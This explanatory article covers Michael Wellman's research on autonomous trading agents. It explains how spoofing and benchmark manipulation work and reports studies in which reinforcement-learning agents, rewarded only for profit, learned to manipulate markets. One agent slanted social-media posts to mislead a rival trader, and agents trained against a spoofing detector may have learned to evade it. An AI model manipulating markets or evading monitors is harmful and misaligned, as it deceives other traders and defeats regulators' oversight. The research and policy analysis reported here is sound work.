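# Michael Wellman on strategic AI agents, autonomous trading and multi-agent risks

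## Who is Michael Wellman, and how does he study agents that trade?

Michael Wellman is a computer scientist at the University of Michigan who works at the intersection of artificial intelligence and economics. He studies software agents that make their own decisions in settings where the result for each depends on what the others do. Since about 2011 his main example has been the trading agent, a program that decides on its own what to buy and sell, and when. In *Written Testimony before the US Senate Committee on Banking* (2023), Wellman argued that algorithmic trading was the first widespread use of autonomous agents in a high-stakes field. If he is right, some of the problems of advanced AI appeared early in financial markets, and other fields can learn from what happened there.

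Wellman earned his doctorate in AI from MIT in 1988, did AI research in the US Air Force, and has spent more than thirty years at the University of Michigan, where he became known for his work on agents and electronic commerce. He won the 2014 Autonomous Agents Research Award, and ACM SIGAI's announcement, *Michael Wellman (2014 Autonomous Agents Research Award)* (2024), credits him with helping to bring economic ideas into the study of multi-agent systems. He has served on advisory committees for the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research and for FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, gave $200,000 to his project on AI threats to the financial system, as Kumar reported in *AI Researcher Michael Wellman* (2016).

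### Why finance

Wellman's proposal for that project began with the 2008 financial crisis. He wrote that financial crises are "essentially information events", in which people change their minds about what assets are worth, or about whether the other side of a contract can pay, and real losses follow. The financial sector is therefore both critical and fragile, and its fragility comes from information, which software agents consume and produce.

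Financial trading was also early to automate. By 2016, according to Kumar, algorithms managed more than half of the trading volume in US shares. In his Senate testimony, Wellman attributes this to the very simple interface between programs and markets, a stream of buy and sell orders. How much of this trading involves AI in any strong sense is hard to know, because firms guard their methods. Wellman infers from hiring, technology spending and occasional leaks that cutting-edge AI is pervasive, but he grants that an algorithm can trade without AI. This secrecy is one of his reasons for doing his research in the open.

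Wellman also has a longer-term motive. He told Kumar that experience with regulating today's agents might yield lessons to apply "when the superintelligence comes along."

In *Autonomous Agents in Financial Markets*, a talk to a colloquium on beneficial AI, Wellman (2016) described three ways algorithms differ from human traders. They react far faster and more precisely, and can coordinate their actions across many markets. They are autonomous, applying programmed or learned models to circumstances that nobody may have anticipated. They are also scalable, because a firm can copy a working method to other securities and exchanges around the world.

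Speed and autonomy made an ordinary mistake very expensive for the brokerage Knight Capital. On August 1, 2012, it lost $440 million in 45 minutes, by the usual figure; the American markets regulator, the SEC (2013), put the eventual loss above $460 million. Knight had left a defective, unused function in the software that routed its orders. When staff installed new code incorrectly, certain orders triggered the old function, which could not detect when an order was complete, so it kept sending more. The router sent over 4 million orders when it had only 212 to fill. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent Knight's personnel 97 emails about the error, but nobody acted on them.

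Nobody at Knight intended any of this, and the software had not learned its behavior. Wellman's project was more concerned with trading agents that work as intended. Its main example was arbitrage, profiting from a difference in price for the same asset, such as by buying a share at $30 in one market and selling it at $32 in another. In a 2016 talk, Wellman described four levels of aggressiveness for an arbitrage program. The first only searches for price gaps. The second tries to widen them by setting off market movements, the third tries to create new ones, for instance with new financial instruments, and the fourth subverts markets maliciously. He proposed building public programs that would search without trading, to give early warning of what private programs might be finding. Most of his later work on manipulation concerns the second level, particularly a trick called spoofing.

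### The order book and how to fake one

Most exchanges use an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell an asset, which other traders can read. Each offer has a quantity and a limit, which is the most a buyer will pay or the least a seller will take. The highest offer to buy is the best bid, and the lowest offer to sell is the best ask. When a new offer's limit meets that of an existing offer on the other side, the exchange matches the two at the earlier offer's price. An unmatched offer stays in the book until somebody trades with it or its owner cancels it.

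Many waiting sell orders suggest that many people want to get out, so a trader who sees them may lower the price at which she is willing to sell. Spoofers exploit this by placing orders they intend to cancel, so that others misread supply or demand.

Wellman's slides illustrate it with a sequence from the case of Michael Coscia, a US-based trader who used a program he designed to spoof oil futures on a London exchange in 2011. The figures come from the British regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, whose *Final Notice* (2013) gives them in full. At the start, the best bid was 115.86 and the best ask was 115.88. Times are in milliseconds.

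| Time | Action by Coscia's program | Lots | Price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | places a small buy order | 17 | 115.86 |
| 23 to 231 | places three large sell orders | 122, 85, 54 (261 in all) | 115.89, 115.88, 115.87 |
| 232 to 234 | buys | 17 | 115.86 |
| 257 to 265 | cancels the large sell orders | 261 | |
| 294 | places a small sell order | 17 | 115.88 |
| 316 to 550 | places three large buy orders | 99, 88, 122 (309 in all) | 115.82, 115.83, 115.86 |
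| 579 | sells | 17 | 115.88 |
| 593 to 609 | cancels the large buy orders | 309 | |

The 261 lots on the sell side made selling pressure look heavy, and someone sold at 115.86 instead of waiting for 115.88. The program then used the same trick in the other direction to sell the 17 lots at the higher price. The whole cycle took 609 milliseconds and earned $340. Coscia's program often repeated it hundreds of times a day, and he made a net profit of $279,920 over six weeks. The FCA fined him $903,176.

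The statistics make it hard to believe that the large orders were sincere. In Brent crude, only 0.1% of his large orders were filled completely, compared with 44.5% of his small ones. If another trader took even part of a large order, the program cancelled all the rest at once, but it didn't do this when a small order was partly filled. The large orders were also conspicuous, typically making up 75% of all the orders near the best prices.

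FCA investigators found that the victims were mostly other high-frequency and automated traders. This fits Wang and Wellman's point in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (2017) that spoofing works only to the extent that traders use the order book to decide what to do. A trader who ignores the book is immune to spoofing, but she also gives up any honest information it holds. Would traders stop using the book once they knew about spoofers?

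### Empirical game-theoretic analysis

Market records cannot settle a question like that, because they show only what traders did under the conditions they had. Even for past events, the records can support competing explanations. In his talk, Wellman cited Johnson and colleagues, who had documented 18,520 ultrafast price jumps and crashes over five years and attributed them to interacting agents. He then cited Golub, Keane and Poon, whose work offered a more mundane explanation, a special type of order that can override the usual routing between exchanges.

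Game theory is the standard tool for working out what people will do when each is responding to the others. Its central idea is the equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no trader can gain by changing only their own. But the textbook method requires writing down the whole game mathematically, and a market with dozens of traders, shifting values and a live order book is too complicated for that unless one leaves out most of the detail. A simulation can keep the detail, but it can produce almost any result, depending on how the programmer tells the simulated traders to behave.

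Wellman's method is empirical game-theoretic analysis, in which the researcher runs simulations to estimate the payoffs from each combination of strategies, then finds the equilibria of the resulting game. The idea grew out of work around 2001 by William Walsh and a group at IBM. Wellman's group at Michigan then developed it over two decades, partly by analyzing the Trading Agent Competition, a series of market games in which research teams entered their own programs. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) surveys this work.

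Researchers start with a list of candidate strategies. In one of the survey's examples, three bidders compete in a series of three auctions, and each bids a fixed fraction of what the next item is worth to it: 30%, 50% or 70%. Researchers then simulate every combination of strategies many times, since luck affects any single run. The auction example used 10,000 simulations, and Wang and Wellman's spoofing study used 20,000 for each combination. Averaging the payoffs gives a table with one entry per combination.

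Then comes the search for equilibria in that table. Write uᵢ(s) for trader i's average payoff when the traders play the combination s. A combination s* is an equilibrium if, for every trader i and every alternative strategy t on the list,

uᵢ(s*) ≥ uᵢ(t, s*₋ᵢ),

where s*₋ᵢ stands for everybody else carrying on as before. In the auctions the only equilibrium in which each bidder sticks to one strategy has all three bidding 30%. Each then earns 51.5, and one who moves alone to 50% drops to 44.2. (Equilibria can also be mixtures, in which traders choose among strategies with certain probabilities.)

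Finally, the researcher adds strategies and repeats the process. A common way to find a new strategy is to hold the other traders at the current equilibrium and search for whatever does best against them. The researcher can search with reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error to raise a numerical reward such as profit. If the new strategy beats those already on the list, the researcher adds it to the list and expands the table.

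The spoofing question fits this scheme. For example, a market might have two traders, each of whom either reads the order book or ignores it. The payoffs below are invented; in a real study they would be averages over thousands of runs. Each cell gives the first trader's payoff, then the second's.

| No spoofer | Second reads | Second ignores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First reads | 5, 5 | 6, 3 |
| First ignores | 3, 6 | 4, 4 |

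If the second trader reads the book, the first earns 5 by reading it and 3 by ignoring it. If the second ignores the book, the first earns 6 by reading it and 4 by ignoring it. The first trader therefore does better by reading in either case, and the same holds for the second. The only equilibrium is for both to read, and each then earns 5, compared with 4 if both ignored the book.

Now let a spoofer in. It hurts readers and leaves a pair of non-readers untouched.

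| With a spoofer | Second reads | Second ignores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First reads | 3.5, 3.5 | 5, 3 |
| First ignores | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

Each trader still does better by reading the order book, earning 3.5 instead of 3 if the other reads it and 5 instead of 4 if the other doesn't. Both therefore keep reading and earn 3.5 each. They would each earn 4 if neither read, but the first to stop would drop to 3. Because both keep reading, the spoofer still has traders to mislead. In Wang and Wellman's simulations, some traders also kept reading the book in most spoofed markets, but there, unlike in this example, reading still benefited traders as a whole.

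Real studies use tables much bigger than two by two, and the amount of simulation needed grows quickly. Three interchangeable traders with three strategies make ten distinct combinations, but 25 traders with ten strategies make more than 52 million. Researchers therefore simulate only part of the table, or use a few players to represent many. Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, devote a fixed amount of simulation to the payoffs that the equilibrium depends on and use a trained model to predict the rest.

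Wellman's group has been studying how to choose which strategies to add. In *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026) use a stricter kind of equilibrium, in which each player must act sensibly at every decision point, given explicit beliefs about what it cannot see. Using it to choose new strategies produced better models of complex games with hidden information than using ordinary equilibrium. Their algorithm handles only two players, far fewer than trade on a stock exchange.

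An equilibrium found by this method holds only among the strategies tried, and no amount of computing removes that limit. In the auction example, the equilibrium is at 30%, the lowest bid on the list, so the table doesn't show whether a bidder would gain by bidding even lower. Adding strategies does not necessarily bring steady progress. Wellman and colleagues give a small game with four strategies in which a player at the first equilibrium could gain 3 by switching to a strategy not yet on the list. That possible gain rises to 4 when a second strategy is added and to 5 when a third is added, and it falls to zero only when the fourth is added.

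Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021), in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, acknowledge that their simulated traders choose from a fixed set of strategies, while a real trader could do anything conceivable. They argue that the equilibrium test at least eliminates the strategies no sensible trader would choose. The finding that traders keep reading the order book despite spoofers therefore depends on the book-reading and spoofing strategies the researchers wrote, and a cleverer version of either could overturn it.

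## Can trading agents learn to manipulate a market?

Wellman's group first wrote manipulative programs by hand to see whether they could work in a simulated market. The group later trained a program to make money, to see whether it would learn to manipulate the market without being told to. Other researchers have since run similar experiments in markets they designed themselves.

### Spoofing traders who learn from the order book

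Wang and Wellman simulated a market for a single asset with either 28 or 65 ordinary traders. The asset's true value moves randomly but tends to return towards 100,000. A session lasts 10,000 time steps, and each trader arrives about once every 200 steps, gets an imprecise reading of the true value, and places an order to buy or sell one unit. The traders have personal reasons to hold more or less of the asset, so they can gain by trading with each other.

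Some traders ignore the order book, except that they may accept the best price on offer. They estimate the asset's value and ask for a random margin of profit. Others use the book through a method called heuristic belief learning, which estimates how likely an order at each price is to succeed. For a buyer considering a price P, the estimate is

f(P) = (B + A) / (B + A + R).

B is the number of recent buy orders at P or less that succeeded, A is the number of sell orders at P or less, and R is the number of buy orders at P or more that failed. A bid at P should succeed if lower bids have succeeded, and it probably won't if higher bids have failed. The buyer then chooses the price that maximizes f(P) multiplied by what she would gain by buying at P.

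The spoofer inflates R. It keeps a buy order for 200 units one price step below the best bid and replaces it whenever the best bid moves. Without a spoofer, the book in the smaller market holds an average of 12 units on each side. In an invented example, B and A add up to 8 and R is 4, so the buyer thinks a bid at P has a 67% chance of being filled. If the 200 fake units all count as failed bids, her estimate drops to 4%, and she offers more. In the simulation, an unfilled order counts only partly as a failure until it has waited about 200 steps. Sellers raise their prices too, because they infer from the many waiting bids that buyers are plentiful.

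Wang and Wellman ran each market with and without the spoofer and kept everything else the same, so any difference came from the fake orders. Spoofing raised prices wherever some traders used the order book. It raised them more in the 28-trader market, possibly because a thin book contains less information from genuine orders to offset the fake one. In markets where most traders used the book, the effect grew over time, as each trader's higher orders seemed to confirm what the others believed. Where most traders ignored the book, their orders helped bring prices back down.

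In the 2021 extension, Wang and Wellman report what this did to the traders' gains and to the spoofer's profit:

| Average result | 28 traders | 65 traders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in total gains of traders who use the book | −184 | −238 |
| Change in total gains of traders who ignore it | +19 | +40 |
| Spoofer's profit without fake orders | 201.8 | 46.3 |
| Spoofer's profit with fake orders | 206.1 | 50.5 |

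The traders who used the order book lost far more than the others gained, but the net loss was under 1% of the traders' maximum possible combined gains from trading. The spoofer also gained little from spoofing. It bought one unit cheaply, placed fake orders for 1,000 steps, and then sold. It would have made most of its profit without the fake orders, because prices drift back to their average.

Wang and Wellman also made spoofing less risky in their simulation than it is in a real market. Their spoofer could cancel its fake orders before anyone else could react, so they never traded, whereas a real spoofer may have to buy what she only pretended to want. But the simulated spoofer sold only one unit, and someone who trades many, as Coscia did, can earn much more from the same small price shift.

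So far the traders had kept the strategies they used before the spoofer arrived. Wang and Wellman then let them choose again, from seven strategies that ignore the order book and four that use it. Some traders still used the book in most markets, but fewer than before, and the traders' total gains were generally lower than without spoofing. Traders seem unable to end spoofing just by pursuing their own interests. However, the spoofer could not change its strategy in response, so these are equilibria only among the other traders.

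The 2021 study also tested a change to the exchange: hiding the best one, two or four price levels on each side of the book. The fake order sits just behind the best bid, so hiding these levels either conceals it or forces the spoofer to place it further away. The spoofer also can't easily see how many genuine orders would trade before its own. Honest traders lose information too, so hiding prices helps only under some conditions. This time Wang and Wellman let the spoofer respond by sending small orders to discover the hidden prices, but the cost and risk exceeded the gains.

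### Catching the manipulator

An exchange could instead look for spoofers and punish them, but they are hard to identify because honest traders also cancel orders all the time. Wang and Wellman cite research finding that traders cancelled 95% of limit orders on Nasdaq, half of them within a second.

A detector also gives manipulators a reason to disguise what they do. In 2020, Wang and Wellman studied a manipulator and a detector that adapt to each other. Wellman later told the Senate that evading detection also weakened the manipulation, but he warned that this may not always hold. The result makes sense for spoofing, because a large order near the best price misleads other traders for the same reason that it looks suspicious. Disguise might weaken manipulation much less in a scheme where every order is genuine, as can be the case when someone manipulates a financial benchmark.

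### Moving a benchmark by trading at a loss

A financial benchmark is a published figure, such as an average price, that determines how much other contracts pay. The best-known case of manipulation concerns LIBOR, an estimate of the interest rate at which banks could borrow from one another. Banks supplied the data and had a financial interest in the result. After the scandal, regulators and academics pressed for benchmarks based on actual trades, which are harder to fake, although a trader can still influence such a benchmark by trading.

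Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman (2019), in *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation*, simulated this with a common benchmark, the volume-weighted average price. If qₖ units change hands at price pₖ in trade k, the benchmark is

β = Σ pₖqₖ / Σ qₖ.

For example, if 10 units trade at 100 and 30 units trade at 104, the benchmark is 103. In the simulation, each trade is for one unit, so β is the average price of all trades in the session.

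The manipulator has holdings outside the market whose value depends on β. Its total payoff is

V = M + ψβ,

where M is what it gains or loses by trading and ψ is the size of its outside holdings, either 40 or −40. With ψ = 40, each point on the benchmark is worth 40 to the manipulator. It can never hold more than 10 units of the asset itself, so it has much more at stake outside the market than inside.

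The manipulator works out a price as an ordinary trader would, then shifts it in the direction that helps its outside holdings. Shearer and colleagues let it choose a shift of 0, 500, 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000. In each market they studied, it chose 2,500, or 2.5% of the asset's average value, in an equilibrium. A manipulator that wants a high benchmark will therefore buy at prices above its own estimate of the asset's value.

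The other ten traders have no stake in the benchmark and ignore the order book. They choose among five strategies, which differ in how readily they accept the best price on offer. Shearer and colleagues simulated each combination of strategies at least 50,000 times to estimate the payoffs.

The manipulator lost money on its trades but gained more than that on its outside holdings. The ten ordinary traders also gained as a group, because the manipulator offered them unusually good prices. Most of the cost fell on those who had taken the other side of the benchmark contracts, who weren't in the market. Unlike in the spoofing simulation, where the victims were traders in the market, nobody who trades with this manipulator has a financial reason to avoid or report it.

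The manipulation also reduced the eleven traders' total gains from trading, excluding the outside contracts, because the manipulator's generous prices led the others to take positions they wouldn't otherwise have wanted.

In this version, people had designed the manipulation. In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, a working paper from the same line of research, Shearer and Rauterberg (2022) compared hand-written strategies with strategies learned through deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks. Again, the manipulators lost money on their trades but gained more from the benchmark. In a 2021 draft, the learning agent beat the hand-written manipulator, although its training had rewarded it only for profit.

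The result depends on the researchers' decision to include the agent's outside holdings in its reward. If the reward had covered trading alone, buying above value would only have lowered the agent's score, and training would have discouraged it. The researchers didn't tell the agent to manipulate the benchmark, but they did reward it for moving the benchmark in its favor. The result therefore doesn't show that every profit-seeking agent will learn to manipulate benchmarks. The danger arises when an agent can influence a price and its reward also depends on that price outside its own trading.

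A firm could easily create this situation without meaning any harm, for instance by rewarding an agent for the value of the firm's whole portfolio. It could remove the incentive by leaving benchmark contracts out of the reward, but then the agent wouldn't account for them when managing the firm's overall risk.

### What other researchers' agents learned

Wang and Wellman wrote their spoofer by hand, which leaves open whether a program could learn to spoof. *Can Algorithms Learn to Manipulate the Order Book in Electronic Markets?* (Cartea, 2023) uses a simple model of the order book to work out when a learning algorithm would learn to spoof, and finds that conditions on Nasdaq were favorable for it. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025) describes Byrd's 2022 experiment, in which a capable agent discovered spoofing by accident when other traders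 used the order book. Both results support Wellman's concern.

A study from July 2026 is less clear-cut than it first appears. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, gave an agent 21 time steps in which to buy and sell a single asset. It had to start and finish with none, so it could expect to profit only through its own effect on the price. A trade of size v moves the price permanently by

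θ|v|^δ,

up for a purchase and down for a sale, with δ = 0.1. A trade 15 times as large therefore moves the price only about 1.3 times as far. This makes manipulation possible. A trader can buy in many small pieces, each of which pushes the price up, and then sell everything at once near the raised price. An extra cost, which rises with the square of each trade's size, keeps her from doing this on an unlimited scale.

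The agent practiced for 500 sessions, seeing only its holdings, the time and the price. Tsaknaki and colleagues compared it with a conventional method that knew the correct form of the equations but had to estimate their parameters from 500 or 5,000 simulated past orders. These are the average profits, in ten-thousandths of a unit of money:

| Volatility | Learning agent | Conventional, 500 orders | Conventional, 5,000 orders |
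| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.002 | 5 | −1,071 | 13 |
| 0.003 | 5 | −2,562 | 1 |
| 0.0168 | 11 | −5,942 | −4,082 |

Given the same amount of data, the learning agent did far better than the conventional method, which traded badly because of errors in its parameter estimates. But the agent's profit was statistically indistinguishable from zero at the highest volatility, the realistic level that Tsaknaki and colleagues had estimated from Microsoft shares in April 2018. The agent made reliable profits only when volatility was five to nine times lower.

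The set-up also made manipulation easier for the agent to learn. At each step, the reward credited it with the value of what it bought, which encouraged it to start by buying. When Tsaknaki and colleagues reversed the sign of that credit, it started by selling. Either order can be profitable in this market, and the agent had to close its position at the end. The market had no order book and no rival traders who might have noticed what the agent was doing. Tsaknaki and colleagues stress that learning doesn't create opportunities for manipulation where none exist.

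Byrd gave a trading agent another means of influence, a language model that could post on social media. The simulated exchange replayed real Nasdaq orders for nine securities on five days. About every 30 seconds, the agent chose how much to buy or sell and a number between −1 and 1 that set the mood of a post, from extremely negative to extremely positive. A small language model then wrote a post about the security in that mood. A second trader sampled recent posts about once a minute and bought or sold according to their general tone. The agent's only reward was the change in its portfolio's value, and it had no information about what the mood number did.

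The agent learned to slant its posts so that the other trader moved in a direction that helped the agent. Its average profit rose 50%, from about $533 to $803, and improved for seven of the nine securities. The other trader's average loss grew only from about $17 to $20, so nearly all of the agent's extra profit came from trading against the replayed orders, which could not react to its actions. Results varied widely between runs, and Byrd does not report a statistical significance test for the increase in profit.

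Both figures come from data the agent had trained on. In an earlier test without any posting, it made an average profit of more than $500 in the hour it had trained on but only about $20 in an unseen half hour. The victim also could not learn to distrust the posts. Byrd suggests replacing it with a trader that learns, which might show how much manipulation it takes before traders ignore the posts. Wang and Wellman had already let their traders respond, at least by choosing among fixed strategies, so their evidence that victims remain exploitable is stronger than Byrd's.

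Some investors buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. Research by Itay Goldstein and Winston Wei Dou, described in Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026), indicates that well-informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate these investors. If so, a price movement would be enough to draw in the victims, without a fake order or a misleading post.

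### Can simulated markets tell us about real ones?

All these simulated markets are much simpler than real ones. Wellman's traders mostly follow simple rules, his spoofer is impossibly fast, and real benchmarks are often much more complex than an average of trade prices. Byrd acknowledges that it is hard to show rigorously that a simulated market is a good enough substitute for a real one.

The simulations are mainly useful for showing that something is possible, and a single clear example can be enough for that. This objection would be serious if they were meant to estimate how common manipulation is or how much it costs. Real cases already show that these tricks work. Coscia's fake orders fooled other firms' automated traders, and American and British regulators fined six banks over $5 billion for manipulating foreign exchange rates, as Shearer and colleagues note. People planned the manipulation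 in those cases, but the simulations show that a program can arrive at something similar when people have only told it what to maximize.

To find out how often this happens in practice, researchers would need to know what real trading agents are rewarded for, as well as what they do, and firms keep that secret.

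## Who is responsible when a trading agent manipulates, and what rules does Wellman want?

Wellman and Uday Rajan, a finance professor at Michigan, set out their views on responsibility in *Ethical Issues for Autonomous Trading Agents* (2017). They argue that as trading agents become more competent, they will be able to act more broadly on their own initiative, so people need to settle the ethical and legal limits and become able to enforce them. Their main example is arbitrage. In a 2016 talk, Wellman described four levels of arbitrage program, which illustrate what broader initiative could mean.

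At the lowest level, a program only looks for price gaps, such as one between an index fund and the shares it owns. If each unit of the fund represents one share worth $30 and another worth $50, the unit should cost about $80. If someone offers $80.50 for it, the program can sell the unit and buy the two shares. At the next level, the program might first spoof the fund's price up to $81 to widen the gap.

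A program at the third level would create new gaps. Wellman's slides mention new financial instruments and "deliberate fragmenting", which presumably means spreading trade in an asset over more markets so that its prices drift apart. At the fourth level, the program would subvert the market. Kumar gives the example of hacking accounts to report false events. People already do this kind of thing. In 2015, for example, somebody filed a fake takeover offer for the cosmetics company Avon on the SEC's public database, and Avon's shares surged.

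Looking for price gaps is legal and hacking is a crime, but the levels in between are harder to judge. A new financial product, for example, might be a useful invention or a trap. In *Ethics and Artificial Intelligence*, the introduction to the journal issue that carried Wellman and Rajan's paper, Boddington, Millican and Wooldridge note that regulators already struggle to tell innovation from manipulation when people make the decisions. They also point out that Wellman and Rajan take the existing financial system for granted. Anyone who doubts that system's values may doubt that its rules are a good model for governing AI elsewhere.

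### The "AI loophole"

By the time of his Senate testimony in September 2023, Wellman had experimental evidence that an agent could learn to manipulate a benchmark. He also told Risk.net, in *AI expert warns of algo-based market manipulation*, that "we would be foolish not to expect" people to use AI to manipulate markets on purpose, more effectively and with less risk of getting caught.

Wellman told the senators that language models would add to the problem. They let trading agents draw on enormous amounts of human writing, and they can question people to get information that might not otherwise be available. They can also spread false information, as in a "pump and dump", where the owners of a share talk up its price and then sell.

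His other worry was that a few firms with exceptional access to information might gain extraordinary advantages in trading, since the most capable AI systems learn from massive datasets. Rules against manipulation wouldn't help much, because a firm can profit from knowing more than everyone else without deceiving anybody.

Wellman used the term "AI loophole" for a gap in much of the law. Legislators generally wrote existing laws assuming that people make the decisions. When an AI system makes them instead, the law might not hold anyone accountable for using it. Coscia, for example, designed his program to spoof, and the design was evidence against him. If he had told a learning program to make a profit and it had learned to place the same orders, his victims would have lost just as much, but investigators would have found no plan to spoof.

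### Why intent is hard to prove

Under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US financial reform law, an order counts as spoofing only if the trader means to cancel it before anyone trades with it. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, has said in guidance that reckless trading is not spoofing. Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, concludes that a firm whose agent spoofs inadvertently may not be breaking the law.

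Byrd's own agent shows how badly the definition fits learned behavior. He trained it with Q-learning, a kind of reinforcement learning in which a program keeps estimates of how much each action will eventually earn in each situation. In simplified form, the estimate for action a in situation s is

Q(s, a) = R + γV,

where R is the immediate reward, V is the expected value of the situation that follows, and γ is a discount on later rewards. The agent could buy at once, place a buy order slightly below the current price, sell, cancel its open orders, replace them, or do nothing. The only goal Byrd gave it was profit.

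In this market, an agent that already owns shares can place extra buy orders, wait for other traders to raise their prices, sell, and then cancel the orders. Through repeated trading, the agent's estimate of the value of placing those orders comes to include the profit from the later sale. But the program doesn't need to store a plan to cancel them. When it places the orders, it has only a high estimate for that action, and it decides later, in a different situation, whether to cancel. Boddington and colleagues ask what would count as intention in such a system, and the wording of Dodd-Frank doesn't settle the question.

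A prosecutor could look for intent among the people involved instead. The programmer set profit as the goal, the firm ran the program, and a broker may have passed on its orders, all without meaning to mislead anyone. A firm that noticed the spoofing and let it continue would have a harder time denying intent, which gives firms a reason not to examine closely what their agents have learned.

Causation is a problem too. Legal scholars argued on Oxford Law Blogs (2021) that liability rules built on intent and causation can stop working when nobody can see how an algorithm reaches its decisions. It may be hard to trace a harmful strategy to a specific choice by its developers. It is also hard to show how far the strategy moved the price, because other traders were reacting to many things at once. A court can't rerun a real market without the spoofer, as Wang and Wellman could with their simulated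 one.

The law is also unsettled on manipulation through genuine trades, even when a person planned it. *Stock Market Manipulation and Its Regulation*, by Fox, Glosten and Rauterberg, describes a sharp split among US federal courts over whether trading alone can ever be illegal manipulation. The agent that learned to move a benchmark used no fake orders or false statements, so its owner might have a defense in some courts even if the law did not require intent.

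### Has US law changed?

Neither Congress nor regulators appear to have changed the intent requirement by late 2026. In April, the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Enforcement Attorneys Analyze AI's Impact on Financial Markets and Trading Regulation* (2026) still listed proof of intent among regulators' main challenges when algorithms develop manipulative patterns on their own. The firm's attorneys were considering Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act, the main federal law against securities fraud, and the wire fraud statute.

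Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee pressed the SEC about AI agents that trade for ordinary investors, including what brokers must do and whether AI developers are accountable, according to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*. After OpenAI's agents hacked another company without human instruction, Joseph Hall of the law firm Davis Polk asked what regulators would do about a similar incident in the securities markets. In *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, he asks whether anything can substitute for scienter, the legal term for a guilty state of mind, when no person is behind a financial crime.

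The agenda for the CFTC's public forum on October 28 included whether and how the agency's rules should apply when autonomous agents trade for people, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026). The agency's chair, Michael Selig, gave the example of a refrigerator that stakes Ether, which means committing cryptocurrency to help run a network in return for a payment. He asked who is accountable for what such software does, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026). Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* reported that he promised a "grounded" approach and invited suggestions from the industry.

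### Rules about conduct

Wellman has worked on remedies with Michael Barr, a law professor who helped design the Dodd-Frank Act, and with Rauterberg and Shearer, who had studied benchmark manipulation with him. They propose defining manipulation by what a trader does, so that a regulator would not have to prove intent. For spoofing, the evidence might resemble the statistics in Coscia's case, which showed that his large orders almost never traded in full.

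A conduct rule would risk catching honest traders, who also cancel most of their orders. Barr and his co-authors would combine a lower burden of proof with lighter penalties, as traffic law does. A mistaken speeding ticket does much less damage than a mistaken prison sentence, so the authorities need less evidence to issue one. But a wealthy firm may treat small fines as a cost of business. In 2020, the CFTC reached a $920 million settlement in one spoofing case, and a lighter penalty might have done little to deter that defendant.

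They would also place duties on brokers. This makes sense because public market data is anonymous, so an outsider usually can't tell whether the same trader placed two orders. A broker can see every order a customer sends through it, but not those sent through other brokers.

They also propose monitoring trading agents and assessing their likely impact. For example, a firm could run a new agent in a simulated market before using it in a real one. In 2022, Byrd tried the more ambitious approach of building the monitoring into training so that the agent would not learn to spoof.

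He began with a simulated market of 1,010 ordinary traders, ten of whom used the order book to predict prices. He added a hand-written spoofer and trained a neural network to recognize its behavior from sequences of 20 actions. The detector gives each sequence a score Θ between 0 and 1, with high scores for those that look like spoofing. On test data from the same simulation, it made almost no mistakes.

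Byrd then used the detector in two ways. In one version, he reduced the agent's reward r for a profitable sale to

r′ = r(1 − Θ).

A profit of $1,000 with a score of 0.9 would therefore count as only $100. In the other version, the agent became less likely to choose an action if adding it to its recent history would look like spoofing. He compared both versions with an agent that had no guidance and one that had no means of cancelling orders:

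| Agent | Average detector score | Agent's average daily profit | Average daily result for traders who use the order book |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unable to cancel orders | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 |
| No guidance | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
| Reduced reward | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 |
| Suspicious actions less likely | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 |

Byrd concludes that the guided agents made good profits without learning to spoof, but the last column gives some reason for doubt. Although the guided agents did far less damage than the unguided one, the traders who used the order book still lost about 47 times as much to them as to the agent that couldn't cancel orders. The guided agents also earned about 50 times as much as that agent. They may have spoofed now and then, or misled the other traders in a way the detector didn't recognize.

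Byrd acknowledges that this kind of guidance can prevent only behavior the detector recognizes, and he recommends using several detectors. Wellman warned the Senate that any improvement in a detector can help a manipulator learn to evade it. His warning applies here too, because an agent that trains against a detector gets constant practice at evading it.

Regulators would also need the technical skill to check what firms tell them. In 2016, Wellman said regulators were "really outgunned" on technology. The CFTC has since begun building its own AI to police markets, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*.

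### The case for leaving markets alone

Some legal scholars doubt that manipulation by trading alone needs a rule, because they think the losses it brings deter traders from trying it. A trader who buys heavily to push up a price has to sell later, which pushes the price back down. She therefore buys at rising prices, sells at falling ones, and pays trading costs both ways. On this view, regulators who pursue such trades will mostly punish people who had honest reasons for them.

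The argument works when buying and selling move the price equally and the trader has nothing else at stake. A benchmark manipulator has her outside contracts at stake, so the argument doesn't cover her. Buying and selling may not have equal effects either. In Tsaknaki and colleagues' simulated market, many small purchases moved the price more than one large sale of the same total size.

Newer research also suggests that manipulation can be profitable without any outside contracts. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, reports that reinforcement-learning algorithms in simulated markets found ways to collude and to manipulate prices for profit, which can make it harder for others to buy and sell. Because the evidence comes from simulations, it shows that such manipulation can be profitable but doesn't rule out that it rarely is in practice.

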